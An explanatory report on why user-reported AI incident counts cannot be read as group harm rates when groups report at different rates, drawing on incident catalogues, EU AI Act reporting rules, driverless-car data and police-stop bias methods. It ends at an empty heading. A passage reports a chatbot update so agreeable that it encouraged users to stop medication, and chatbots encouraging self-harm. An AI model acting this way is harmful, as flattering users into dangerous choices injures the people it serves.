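# Estimating group harm rates from user-reported AI incidents when groups report at different rates

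## Why can report counts not be read as harm rates?

AI incident reports are accounts of harm from an AI system in ordinary use, which the person harmed may send to the company that runs the system, a regulator or a public database. Companies, regulators and researchers would like to use these reports to learn how often a system fails and whether it fails some groups more than others. But a report exists only if someone was harmed and then decided to report it, and people differ widely in how readily they report. A low report count could mean that a group's members are rarely harmed, or that they are often harmed but rarely report it. Researchers who study police stops have long worked on a related problem, because police records cover only the people officers chose to stop.

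A raw incident count depends on how readily people notice and report incidents, how widely they use the system, and how often a use ends in harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot encouraged the thoughts or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mostly from news articles, held two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Using figures published by OpenAI, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that these harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, while all conversations in which users sought such support rose from about 4 million to 12 million. Entries therefore rose sixfold while harmful conversations rose about 1.7-fold, and the share of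 conversations that were harmful fell from roughly 60% to 33%. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to every other company's chatbots. After allowing for error, the method gives only about a 59% probability that exposure grew while harm per conversation fell, and the database entries alone could not have supported even that conclusion.

### The notation and a running example

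Exposure, written N, is the number of interactions, decisions or users in which the system could have caused the harm. The choice of unit changes the estimated harm rate. For AI in hospitals, *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) considers counting model outputs, clinical decisions in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, or patient encounters in which an AI system is active. A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, most of which no clinician looks at, so the same ten injuries would give a much lower rate per output than per encounter.

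The harm rate, h, is the share of a group's exposures that end in the harm under study. The reporting propensity, p, is the probability that a harmed person in the group files a report. Out of N exposures, N × h end in harm, and a fraction p of those lead to a report. Hence

expected reports = N × h × p.

Dividing a group's report count by its exposure gives its report rate. This rate equals h × p if there are no false reports, meaning reports where the harm as defined did not occur. The harm ratio, one group's harm rate divided by another's, is the usual measure of disparity between them.

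Suppose two groups use the same system. Group A has 100,000 interactions, 2% of them end in harm, and 10% of the harmed people report. Group B has 50,000 interactions, 4% of them end in harm, and only 3% of the harmed people report. For simplicity, each harmful interaction involves a different person. The last column below gives an alternative account of group B, with less harm and more reporting.

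| | Group A | Group B | Group B, rival account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (N) | 100,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Harm rate (h) | 2% | 4% | 1.2% |
| Harmed people (N × h) | 2,000 | 2,000 | 600 |
| Reporting propensity (p) | 10% | 3% | 10% |
| Expected reports (N × h × p) | 200 | 60 | 60 |
| Report rate (h × p) | 0.2% | 0.12% | 0.12% |

B suffers harm twice as often as A, so the harm ratio is 2. Its report rate, however, is only 0.6 times A's. The gap between the two figures is entirely due to reporting:

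ratio of report rates = harm ratio × ratio of reporting propensities = 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

An analyst who treated report rates as harm rates would therefore get the direction of the disparity wrong and might well assign engineers to group A's problems.

### Why more reports of the same kind do not help

Under the rival account, B's harm rate is 1.2% and its members report as readily as A's. This account also predicts 60 reports on average. Each exposure leads to harm with probability h, and each harm leads to a report with probability p, so each exposure produces a report with probability h × p. If exposures are independent, the number of reports follows a binomial distribution that depends only on N and h × p. That product is 0.12% under both accounts (4% × 3% and 1.2% × 10%), so they give the same probability to every possible count, and no count can be evidence for one over the other.

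Statisticians usually express this problem with the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. Bradshaw and Blei (2024), in *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses*, credit Moreno and Girón (1998) with showing that such counts can be used to estimate only the event rate times the reporting probability, so any two pairs of values with the same product fit the data equally well. For example, reported assaults at US colleges grew by nearly 50% between 2014 and 2018. This could be bad news, if more assaults occurred, or good news, if more students came forward.

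Reported counts are always consistent with every harm being reported, as Brennan, Bannick and colleagues (2021) point out in *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data*. For group B, that would mean a harm rate of 0.12% and a reporting propensity of 100%. At the other extreme, every one of B's interactions ends in harm and 0.12% of the victims report it. Any combination in between whose product is 0.12% fits equally well.

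Collecting more data makes the estimate of the report rate more precise but does not help determine the harm rate. With 60 reports from 50,000 interactions, a standard 95% interval for B's report rate runs from about 0.09% to 0.15%. If the system ran a hundred times longer and produced 6,000 reports from 5 million interactions, the interval would shrink to between 0.117% and 0.123%, but the analyst would be no closer to choosing between a harm rate of 4% and one of 1.2%.

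This is an identification problem. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, distinguishes between statistical imprecision, which comes from observing only a sample, and identification problems, which persist however large the sample grows. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind, together with stated assumptions, would fix its value. With known exposure and no false reports, the counts identify B's report rate but neither its harm rate nor its reporting propensity. Identification can also be partial. *A general theory of identification* (2020) defines an identification region as the set of values consistent with the data and the assumptions. For B's harm rate, that region runs from 0.12% to 100%. The report rate sets the lower bound, but the region is of little use for comparing groups.

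A Bayesian analysis can't separate harm from reporting using only the report counts and neutral starting assumptions about both. Bradshaw and Blei recount that Moreno and Girón tried standard "uninformative" assumptions, and some of them produced an infinite estimate of the true number of events. Bradshaw and Blei instead separate the two factors using a national crime survey, which asks people about crimes whether or not they reported them. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) likewise holds that the counts need extra information, such as a set of observations known to be completely reported. In each case, the split between harm and reporting comes from the added information and can be no more reliable than that information.

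### Unknown exposure, unknown reporting and false reports

In the running example, the analyst knows N and can trust every report. Real reporting systems often lack both advantages. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of problems with medical devices, but warns in *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* that these reports alone cannot establish how common a problem is. Its reasons include under-reporting, inaccuracies in reports, a lack of verification that the device caused the event, and missing information about how often people use the devices.

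These gaps need different fixes. Usage records can supply exposure, but estimating reporting propensity requires some evidence about people who were harmed and did not report it. Investigators can check individual reports and remove false ones, which add to the count without adding to the harm, but even removing every false report provides no information about unreported harm. An analyst who fixes one gap can easily overlook the others. Exposure gets a lot of attention, but knowing it only turns a count into a report rate.

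Exposure data can be missing even for vehicles, the standard example of a domain where miles driven provides a natural unit and exposure is known. Companies that test driverless cars in the US must report crashes but not miles, and only the robotaxi company Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Among crashes serious enough for a person to have reported them to the police, the study counted 50 involving vehicles of the company Cruise and 10 involving those of its rival Zoox, but these counts cannot be converted to rates without mileage. Santoro is therefore too generous in writing that the missing-denominator problem largely does not exist for vehicles.

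Waymo's crash counts can be converted to rates because the company publishes its mileage. It reports 220.6 million driverless miles through March 2026, with 0.71 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 3.91. Differences in reporting complicate this comparison, because human drivers and driverless-car companies are in effect two groups that report crashes at very different rates. IIHS says that around half of all human drivers' crashes and a third of their injury crashes go unreported, whereas companies have strong reasons to report every crash that qualifies. Until a rule change in 2025, that included incidents as minor as a scraped undercarriage in a parking lot.

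There are two ways to correct for unequal reporting, and the vehicle studies use both. IIHS made the reporting comparable by excluding driverless-car crashes that an ordinary driver would probably not have reported. Only 22% of 736 crashes remained, and on this basis Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often per mile than human drivers. Waymo instead adjusted the human figures upward, using a government estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. If that means dividing the police-reported rate by 0.68, then without the correction the human benchmark would be about 2.7 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 73%. Waymo's rate is lower either way, mostly because the difference is so large. The 32% estimate comes from sources other than police reports, including insurance data and a national phone survey, and Waymo acknowledges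 that the true share may differ between cities.

Reporting also varies among manufacturers. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, cautions in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that a carmaker whose vehicles transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that must wait for owners to contact it, simply because it learns of more of them.

Much less is known about how often AI is used in hiring. Santoro notes that employers need not disclose when AI helps screen applicants, and that vendors do not publish volumes. Much of what is public comes from a lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*, over software that employers use to handle job applications. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's AI recommendation system discriminated by race, age and disability,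 and four other plaintiffs over forty say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and were rejected almost every time. This account does not settle whether a rate should count applicants or applications, and one person may submit hundreds of applications.

According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), Workday told the court that its software tools were involved in 1.1 billion rejections. That number should not be taken as N, because it leaves out successful applications and may well include many that no AI feature touched. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's position that each customer decides which of the disputed features to turn on and how to configure them, and that it sees no evidence that its AI scored the more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. So the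 two sides disagree about who was exposed, even before the question of whether those people were harmed.

### Harm ratio, harm rate and causal effect

The decision determines how much of this an analyst needs to know. People who ask whether a system "harms group B more" may mean the harm ratio, each group's absolute harm rate, or the causal effect of belonging to the group.

The harm ratio requires the least information. The analyst needs only each group's share of the exposure and the ratio of the groups' reporting propensities, not the total exposure or either propensity itself. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) builds on this. It assumes that the analyst knows each group's share of the people who deal with a system, and compares that with the group's share of the reports. In the running example, B accounts for a third of the interactions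 but 23% of the reports, so it looks under-represented. The analyst could recover the harm ratio of 2 only by knowing how the groups differ in reporting.

Ecologists, who see only some of the animals they try to count, have reached a similar view. Barker, Schofield and colleagues (2018), in *On the reliability of N‐mixture models for count data*, conclude that if the chance of detecting an animal is constant, counts reliably show how abundance compares between places, but absolute numbers need separate data on detection. Mengesha and colleagues apply the same reasoning over time when they argue that stable biases cancel out in a comparison between two years. Comparing groups this way requires that they report harms equally readily, and someone who assumed this of A and B would put the harm ratio at 0.6.

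A ratio is enough for deciding where to look first, and it is close to what decides a discrimination claim. In the Workday case, Akin Gump's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* describes the critical issue as disparate impact on applicants over forty, meaning that a practice applied to everyone has worse results for them. This compares them with younger applicants, whatever the overall rejection rate.

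Decisions about whether to withdraw a system or how much money to set aside for compensation depend on absolute harm rates. A harm ratio of 2 could mean 4% against 2%, or 0.004% against 0.002%, and few people would respond to both in the same way. The FDA needs absolute rates when it weighs a device's benefits against its risks. FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* says that incident reports contribute to those assessments but cannot by themselves show how common an event is. An absolute rate is harder to recover than a ratio because it requires the actual exposure and reporting propensity.

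The causal effect of group membership matters for choosing a remedy. Suppose a system handles easy and hard tasks, and 1% of easy tasks and 5% of hard tasks end in harm, whoever the user is. If three quarters of A's tasks are easy and three quarters of B's are hard, the harm rates are 2% and 4%. B's rate is twice A's, yet the system treats an A user and a B user with the same task identically. Retraining the model to ignore group membership would then achieve nothing, while improving it on hard tasks would help B most. The same rates could also arise from a system that does worse on all kinds of B's requests, perhaps because it handles B's dialect poorly. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing users from the two groups on similar tasks, in addition to everything needed to estimate the harm ratio. Even if every harmed person in both groups filed a report, an analyst could calculate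 both harm rates in the example but could not tell which kind of system produced them.

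## Who reports AI harms, and how much does reporting vary between groups?

The running example assumed that B's members report at 0.3 times A's rate. For real AI systems, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) list who is more likely to report, and why, among the open research questions in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*. What an analyst can learn depends on who files the reports, whether the reports show the harmed person's group, and whether anyone knows the exposure behind them. The table compares the main kinds of record as of the end of 2026.

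| Record | Who files | Group of the harmed person | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| News-based catalogues | Journalists, then editors, contributors or software | Only if the article mentions it | Unknown |
| Individual reports about one system | Anyone the system affects | If the form asks | Known if the operator shares it |
| In-product feedback | Users | Partly, from account details | Known to the company |
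| Complaints to regulators | Customers, or anyone alleging a breach of the law | If the form asks | Usually unknown |
| Mandatory company reports | Developers and providers | If the rules require it | Known to the company, but not necessarily to the regulator |

### News-based catalogues

Three public catalogues collect incidents involving any AI system, mostly from the news. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC take suggestions from the public, and their editors decide what to include. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, gathers news reports worldwide and groups those about the same event. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the three catalogues in *Whose Risks Count?* and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026, of which 6,129 came from the OECD monitor.

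Companies contribute little to this record. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 of the incidents to the securities filings of the companies involved, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society (Wei and Heim, 2026, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*). So a harm usually appears in a catalogue only if someone notices it and tells a journalist, the journalist finds it worth a story, and an editor or a piece of software picks up the story. The reporting propensity for a catalogue is the chance that all of this happens.

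The chance that a harm is recorded probably varies widely between groups. News-based catalogues over-represent sudden, dramatic events covered in English, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, and under-represent harms that are chronic or spread thinly over many people. A group whose members suffer small, repeated harms, or live where the press writes in another language, will have few entries even if the system fails them often.

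Even with perfect news coverage, counting entries would not give the number of harms. Of the twelve entries on chatbots and self-harm that Mengesha and colleagues matched for 2025, six concerned individual people, three described safety tests and three were composite accounts of wider problems. They estimate that there were about 10,000 to 110,000 harms behind the twelve entries. Other entries describe no particular failure. Dai and colleagues cite an entry about New Orleans police using facial recognition software that the city had banned. The harm there is the use of the software itself, so there is no set of exposures from which to calculate a harm rate.

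Group membership is another weak point because catalogue users have to infer it from the article. Journalists may well mention a victim's race when a false facial recognition match leads to an arrest but omit it when a chatbot gives bad medical advice. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 from the OECD monitor and 188 from the other two catalogues. They list uncertainty about age among the threats to their findings. Based on Allmendinger and colleagues' totals, child cases would make up about 19% of the OECD monitor's incidents but only 7% of the others'. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different inclusion rules, but a gap this large suggests that a group's share of entries depends heavily on the catalogue. Neither percentage measures how often AI systems harm children.

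### Individual reports about one system

Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, which avoids several of these problems. An organisation picks one system, such as a bank's loan algorithm, and invites everyone the system affects to report experiences they consider harmful. It then analyses the reports together over time and acts when they show a pattern. Incident catalogues don't focus on a single system, and "bug bounties", in which companies pay people to find faults, usually deal with each report separately. Dai and colleagues know of no such scheme for AI in mainstream use.

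Fixing the system and the affected population in advance helps in estimating group rates. In a hypothetical case from the earlier work *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, a non-profit collects reports from a bank's loan applicants, who state their demographic group and say why they suspect discrimination. The bank's applicants can be counted, and the bank could in principle break the total down by group, but the non-profit would need the bank's help to do so. Dai and colleagues note that an outside organisation would know almost nothing beyond what the reports contain, whereas a company collecting reports on its own product has the most information but can also ignore what it finds. A hospital that collects reports about a product it has bought falls somewhere between.

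Dai and colleagues' example of a working system outside AI is VAERS, the US system for reporting health problems after vaccination, whose reports include the person's demographic details. Early in the Covid-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, and took it for a general side effect. Later analysis found the excess mainly in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that breaking the reports down by demographic group from the start would have revealed this sooner. Their argument is plausible for a large excess of one unusual condition, but weaker for moderate differences between groups, because differences in how readily groups report could produce or hide them.

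They describe three ways an organiser can handle unequal reporting: take the reports as they come, assume a limit on how much groups differ in their propensity to report, or look for outside information, for example by verifying some of the reports. Verification helps only with false reports, not with harm that nobody reported.

### Feedback inside the product

Many AI products let users rate or flag an answer immediately. The company can measure exposure because it can count its own conversations, and it often has their text. For example, Anthropic's Clio tool sorts batches of conversations with its Claude models into topics, whether or not the users complained. A company may also know a user's language and country, but it seldom knows their race.

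According to Wei and Heim, not every developer of general-purpose AI has a channel for reporting harm, and the existing forms do not always capture what happened. Users also differ in how they use these channels. In a study of an AI tool that writes up medical appointments, Dai and colleagues found that clinicians varied in how they gave feedback, but the study did not yet correct for this. The clinicians all worked for one hospital system and used one product. Differences may well be larger among users of a general-purpose chatbot, who are far more varied.

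Harm is harder to estimate from reports when the person harmed is not a user. In 2023, students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude images of female classmates. The girls never opened the app, so a feedback button inside it could have reached only the people who made the images. Jiao and colleagues note more generally that a harmed child is often not the person who accepted the terms, set up the system or could seek a remedy. A reporting propensity of zero is a worse statistical problem than a low one, because the channel yields zero reports whether the group's harm rate is 1% or 50%, and no correction factor can recover the rate.

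### Complaints to regulators

Article 85 of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement of the Act complain to the national authority that supervises AI products. The authority must take complaints into account in its work. The article does not entitle the complainant to a decision or compensation, but it leaves other legal remedies open.

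A complaint under Article 85 alleges a breach of the law, not harm. A company can break a rule without hurting anybody, so a legally justified complaint may be a false report in the sense used here. Harm can also occur when a system meets every legal requirement. For now, most rules for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, policing and access to essential services, do not yet apply. A rejected applicant who thinks a screening tool is inaccurate for older people therefore cannot yet complain that it breaches those rules, though discrimination law may offer another route.

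Finding the right authority can also be difficult. In summer 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) listed only five countries that had notified the European Commission of their contact points, plus three whose notifications awaited a final national decision. The Commission's AI Office supervises some large providers, and the 2026 amendments to the Act, in the text from the Council of the European Union (2026), allow the Office to use its investigative powers after receiving an Article 85 complaint. The Commission has since opened a general complaints tool for individuals and organisations, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. People's chances of finding somewhere to complain therefore vary by country, even when they are equally willing to complain.

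The US has an older complaints system for financial services, some of which use AI. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the company concerned, which must respond. Dai and colleagues criticise this system for focusing on individual cases, though they note that academics have found worrying patterns by analysing the complaints together. The guaranteed response gives people a reason to report, but it may also mean that people with a specific sum of money to recover are overrepresented among complainants.

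### Mandatory company reports

Laws in several places require companies to report AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues list the EU, California and, from 2027, New York. Wei and Heim had already counted China and South Korea in November 2025, so Mengesha and colleagues seem to be wrong that nowhere else had such a duty as of May 2026. China requires providers of generative AI to give users a way to report problems, and to report illegal content to the government. California's and New York's laws cover only a handful of leading developers and concern catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a system. California also sets up a hotline for the public.

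The EU AI Act creates two separate duties to report serious incidents, according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025). Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report to the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the obligations on general-purpose models apply from August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report to national authorities, or to the AI Office where it is the supervisor.

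The reporting duty in Article 73 of the EU's AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the original start date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. In July 2026 the EU published amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement covers three sections of the Act's Chapter III, so it doesn't affect Article 73, which is in another chapter.

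In practice, Article 73 appears to apply to almost nothing yet, because the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems put on the market before the new dates unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. On this reading, Article 73 reports will begin to accumulate only from December 2027, and a hiring tool sold before then may never generate one if it is never substantially redesigned.

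Outsiders will have little access to the reports when they arrive, because providers send them to the authorities, who have no duty to publish or combine them. The legal definition of a serious incident also leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious. And a company can report only the harms it knows about. If it learns of harm mainly through its users' complaints, its reports will reflect any differences in who complains. In that case, a legal duty to report changes what the company does with the complaints it receives, but it doesn't help people who never complained.

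Securities filings are a public alternative in the US, where listed companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. For half of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues examined, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to democratic processes. Under an investor test, companies have little reason to mention harm to people who are unlikely to sue or switch to a competitor, and those may be the same people who seldom file reports.

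### Why groups report at different rates

To report a harm, a person has to notice it, know where to report it and decide that reporting is worth the trouble. The reporting propensity is the product of the chances of completing each step, so moderate gaps between groups at each step can compound into a large gap in reporting. The invented figures below produce the propensities in the running example.

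| | Group A | Group B | B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices the harm | 50% | 30% | 0.6 |
| Knows where to report it, having noticed | 40% | 25% | 0.625 |
| Files a report, having noticed and knowing where | 50% | 40% | 0.8 |
| Reporting propensity | 10% | 3% | 0.3 |

Members of B are at least 0.6 times as likely as members of A to continue at every step, yet they end up reporting less than a third as often. Making the channel equally well known in both groups would raise B's propensity to report only from 3% to 4.8%.

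Unfair decisions are an especially hard kind of harm to notice. A rejected loan applicant does not see how the system treated similar applicants. In one study that Dai and colleagues cite, people examining algorithms for problems were unsure whether a behaviour was harmful without knowing what others had experienced. The AI Act may help a little. *Section 4*, an online guide to the Act's remedies, describes a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision with legal effects, although an explanation of one decision does not compare it with decisions about other people.

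Whether people know about the reporting channel depends partly on how the organiser publicises it. A button next to each answer reaches every user, while advertisements on a social media platform reach only its users. Either may be useless to people who cannot read the language of the form.

Whether people report a harm depends partly on whether they trust the organization that receives the report. For example, pilots and other aviation workers can report their own mistakes to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. The aviation regulator handed the system to NASA, which has no power over airlines and can keep reporters anonymous, and Wei and Heim credit this separation with building confidence in the system. People who fear that a complaint could affect their job, benefits or immigration status have a similar reason to care who receives it. A regulator's records may therefore show almost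 no harm to a group that distrusts the authorities, while a charity's records show much more.

People also weigh the effort of reporting against what they expect to gain. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that AI reporting systems will fail unless they suit the incentives of their intended users, and that broad or ambiguous requirements can discourage reports or produce many poor ones. They recommend making reports mandatory only for severe, narrowly defined events at first, and keeping reports of lesser harms voluntary. That would keep costs down, but unequal reporting would then distort the record most for the everyday failures that are likely to make up most of the harm.

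People report serious harms more readily than minor ones, as American drivers do with crashes. Two groups can therefore have different overall reporting rates even if they are equally likely to report a harm of the same severity. Suppose everyone reports 17% of serious harms and 3% of minor ones. If half of group A's harms are serious and all of group B's are minor, A reports 10% of its harms and B reports 3%. Translating the form or building trust would not close this gap. Counting serious and minor harms separately would solve the problem, because the two groups report at the same rate within each category.

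Social media also favors harms that many people share and can easily show to others. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT so agreeable that it encouraged users to stop taking their medication. Users posted many examples on Twitter, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues contrast this with Reddit threads about people who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of conversation with the chatbot. Those threads did not lead to such a rapid change. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the delusions were harder to fix, but they suspect that individual stories on Reddit also carried less weight than many similar posts on Twitter. A failure that affects only a small group is unlikely to prompt that many posts.

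### Measuring the difference

To measure how likely people are to report harm, researchers have to start with people who were harmed and find out which of them reported it. Crime surveys, like the one Bradshaw and Blei relied on, do this with a sample of the public. A regulator that wins a fraud case may have the company's customer list and can check which of the victims complained. Either method could give a separate reporting rate for each group if the sample or list is large enough and includes each person's group.

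Another option is to recruit people before any harm occurs. In 2020 and 2021 the non-profit Mozilla asked volunteers to install a browser extension and use it to flag YouTube videos they regretted watching. Dai and colleagues cite Mozilla's finding that YouTube's recommendations served non-English speakers worst. Such a panel removes one source of unequal reporting, because every member knows how to report. Members still differ in what they regret or bother to flag, and they may not resemble other users of their language.

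Respondents to a survey on AI harm can describe only the harms they noticed. Crime surveys have this problem less often, because people usually know when someone has robbed them. With the figures in the table above, a perfectly accurate survey would find that A's members report 20% of the harms they notice and B's members 10%. An analyst who took those as the reporting propensities would divide the ratio of report rates, 0.6, by 0.5 and get a harm ratio of 1.2. That is the correct ratio for noticed harm, and it correctly identifies which group experiences more harm, but the true ratio for all harm is 2. People who ignore reporting forms may also ignore surveys, which could distort the answer further. Finding the harms that nobody noticed requires examining the interactions themselves, which usually only the company has.

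## How do studies of police stops handle records filtered by selection?

Police forces record the people officers stop, but usually not the people officers see and let pass. Studies of discrimination that use these records face a version of the reporting problem, with the officer's decision to stop someone as the selection step. If race affects that decision, the minority and white civilians in the records are not comparable groups, however many records there are. The main studies examine whether officers use force more readily against minority civilians, using data on about 5 million pedestrian stops that police recorded between 2003 and 2013 under New York City's "Stop, Question and Frisk" programme.

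### How a comparison of stopped people can hide discrimination

An encounter here means that an officer sees a civilian, whether or not the officer then acts. Suppose officers have 1,000 encounters with minority civilians and 1,000 with white civilians, in identical circumstances. In each group, 200 people seem to be committing a serious offence such as assault, and officers stop all of them. Another 100 are doing something minor, such as jaywalking, and officers stop them only if they belong to a minority. Officers stop none of the remaining 700.

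| | Minority civilians | White civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stops for serious behaviour | 200 | 200 |
| Uses of force in those stops | 60 (30%) | 48 (24%) |
| Stops for minor behaviour | 100 | 0 |
| Uses of force in those stops | 12 (12%) | 0 |
| All stops | 300 | 200 |
| Force as a share of stops | 72 (24%) | 48 (24%) |
| Force as a share of encounters | 7.2% | 4.8% |

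Officers in this example discriminate in two ways: they stop minority civilians for jaywalking but ignore it in white civilians, and they use more force against minority civilians in serious cases. An analyst who has only the stop records sees force in 24% of stops for both groups and may conclude that race makes no difference. Officers seldom use force in jaywalking stops, so these stops lower the minority average and hide the gap in serious cases. If officers had stopped 200 minority jaywalkers instead of 100, they would have used force in only 21% of minority stops and would have appeared biased against white civilians.

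To correct for selection, studies usually compare stops with the same recorded precinct, time of day and suspected crime. This works only if the records distinguish serious cases from minor ones. An officer's suspicion or sense of threat affects both the decision to stop someone and the force used afterward, but records seldom capture it reliably.

### Four types of encounter

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, worked out how large this error is and what an analyst can do about it. They define discrimination as a causal effect of race, meaning that the officer would have acted differently toward a white person doing the same thing at the same place and time. This definition covers what happens within an encounter but not earlier decisions, such as sending more officers to minority neighbourhoods.

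Studies of police stops sort encounters by whether the officer would stop a civilian of each race. D is 1 for a minority civilian and 0 for a white one. M(1) is 1 if the officer would stop a minority civilian in that encounter and 0 otherwise, and M(0) is the same for a white civilian. The possible pairs of M(1) and M(0) give four types of encounter, which statisticians call principal strata.

| | Would stop a white civilian, M(0) = 1 | Would not, M(0) = 0 |
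|---|---|---|
| Would stop a minority civilian, M(1) = 1 | Always-stop (assault) | Minority-only stop (jaywalking) |
| Would not, M(1) = 0 | White-only stop | Never-stop |

The recorded stops of minority civilians include both always-stops and minority-only stops. Nobody can tell from a record which type a particular stop was, because that depends on whether the officer would also have stopped a white civilian in the same situation.

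Knox and colleagues then make four assumptions, which are written below in symbols. Y(d, m) is 1 if the officer would use force against a civilian of race d, where m is 1 if there is a stop and 0 if not. X is the recorded context, E is an average, and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of".

| Assumption | In symbols | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| No force without a recorded stop | Y(d, 0) = 0 | Officers leave minor uses of force out of the files |
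| No white-only stops | M(1) ≥ M(0) | Officers suspect a white person in a mostly Black area of buying drugs |
| Minority-only stops are no more prone to force than always-stops, for civilians of the same race | E[Y(d, m)] in always-stops ≥ E[Y(d, m)] in minority-only stops, given X | Officers pick out minority civilians in the encounters most likely to turn violent |
| Race is as good as random, given the context | M(d) ⊥ D given X; Y(d, m) ⊥ D given M(0), M(1) and X | Officers carry heavier weapons in minority neighbourhoods, and X omits the neighbourhood |

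The analysis depends most on the assumption about random race. Knox and colleagues say that without it the range of possible effects is too wide to be informative, and that nobody can test it without data on people whom officers did not stop. They do not claim that it is true, but they argue that every study of this kind already relies on it and that the selection problem remains even if it holds.

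### From the assumptions to bounds

Let f₁ be the share of minority stops that involve force, f₀ the same share for white stops, and ρ (rho) the share of minority stops that are minority-only. Imagine replacing every stopped minority civilian with a white one. In a fraction ρ of cases the officer would now let the person pass, so there would be no force. In the rest, the officer would use force at the white rate, f₀. The white rate is the right one to use because, with no white-only stops, every white stop is an always-stop, and because race is as good as random. The force rate would therefore fall from f₁ to (1 − ρ) × f₀, and the effect of race on the stopped minority civilians is

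f₁ − (1 − ρ) × f₀ = (f₁ − f₀) + ρ × f₀.

The ordinary comparison, f₁ − f₀, omits the last term, so it is too low whenever officers make any minority-only stops and ever use force against white people. In the example, ρ is 100 out of 300, or one third. The ordinary comparison gives zero, and the correction adds one third of 24%, or 8 percentage points. Over 300 stops, that is 24 uses of force that would not have happened if the people stopped had been white, which matches the difference between 72 and 48 in the table.

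To find the average effect over all stops, the analyst also has to estimate what would have happened to the 200 stopped white civilians if they had belonged to a minority. The files do not show how the 72 uses of force against minority civilians divide between serious and minor stops, so the analyst can only find a range. The analyst assumes that serious stops are at least as likely to involve force as minor ones, so the rate in serious stops is at least 24%. It is at most 36%, the rate if all 72 uses occurred in the 200 serious stops. The white civilians would then have experienced between 48 and 72 uses of force instead of 48, an increase of 0 to 24. Adding this increase to the 24 above gives between 24 and 48 uses of force due to race over all 500 stops. The true figure in the example is 36.

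In general, if q is the minority share of stops, the lower bound on the average effect is (f₁ − f₀) + ρ × f₀ × q. The upper bound adds f₁ × (1 − q) × ρ/(1 − ρ) to the lower bound, provided there are enough always-stops to account for all the recorded force. Knox and colleagues prove that nobody can narrow these bounds without more data or stronger assumptions.

The bounds require a value for ρ, which cannot be determined from the files because any value from zero up to, but not including, one could have produced the same records. In the example, the estimate for minority civilians is no extra uses of force if ρ is zero and 36 if ρ is one half. The method therefore replaces a hidden assumption that officers never discriminate in stops with an explicit value for ρ, which has to come from outside the files.

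A wrong assumption also biases the estimate. Suppose that 50 of the 700 unremarkable encounters in each group are white-only, and that officers use force against 12% of the white people they stop in them. Officers then stop 250 white people in total and use force against 54 of them, or 21.6%. The true effect on the stopped minority civilians is still 24 extra uses of force, but the formula now gives about 29.

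### The New York data

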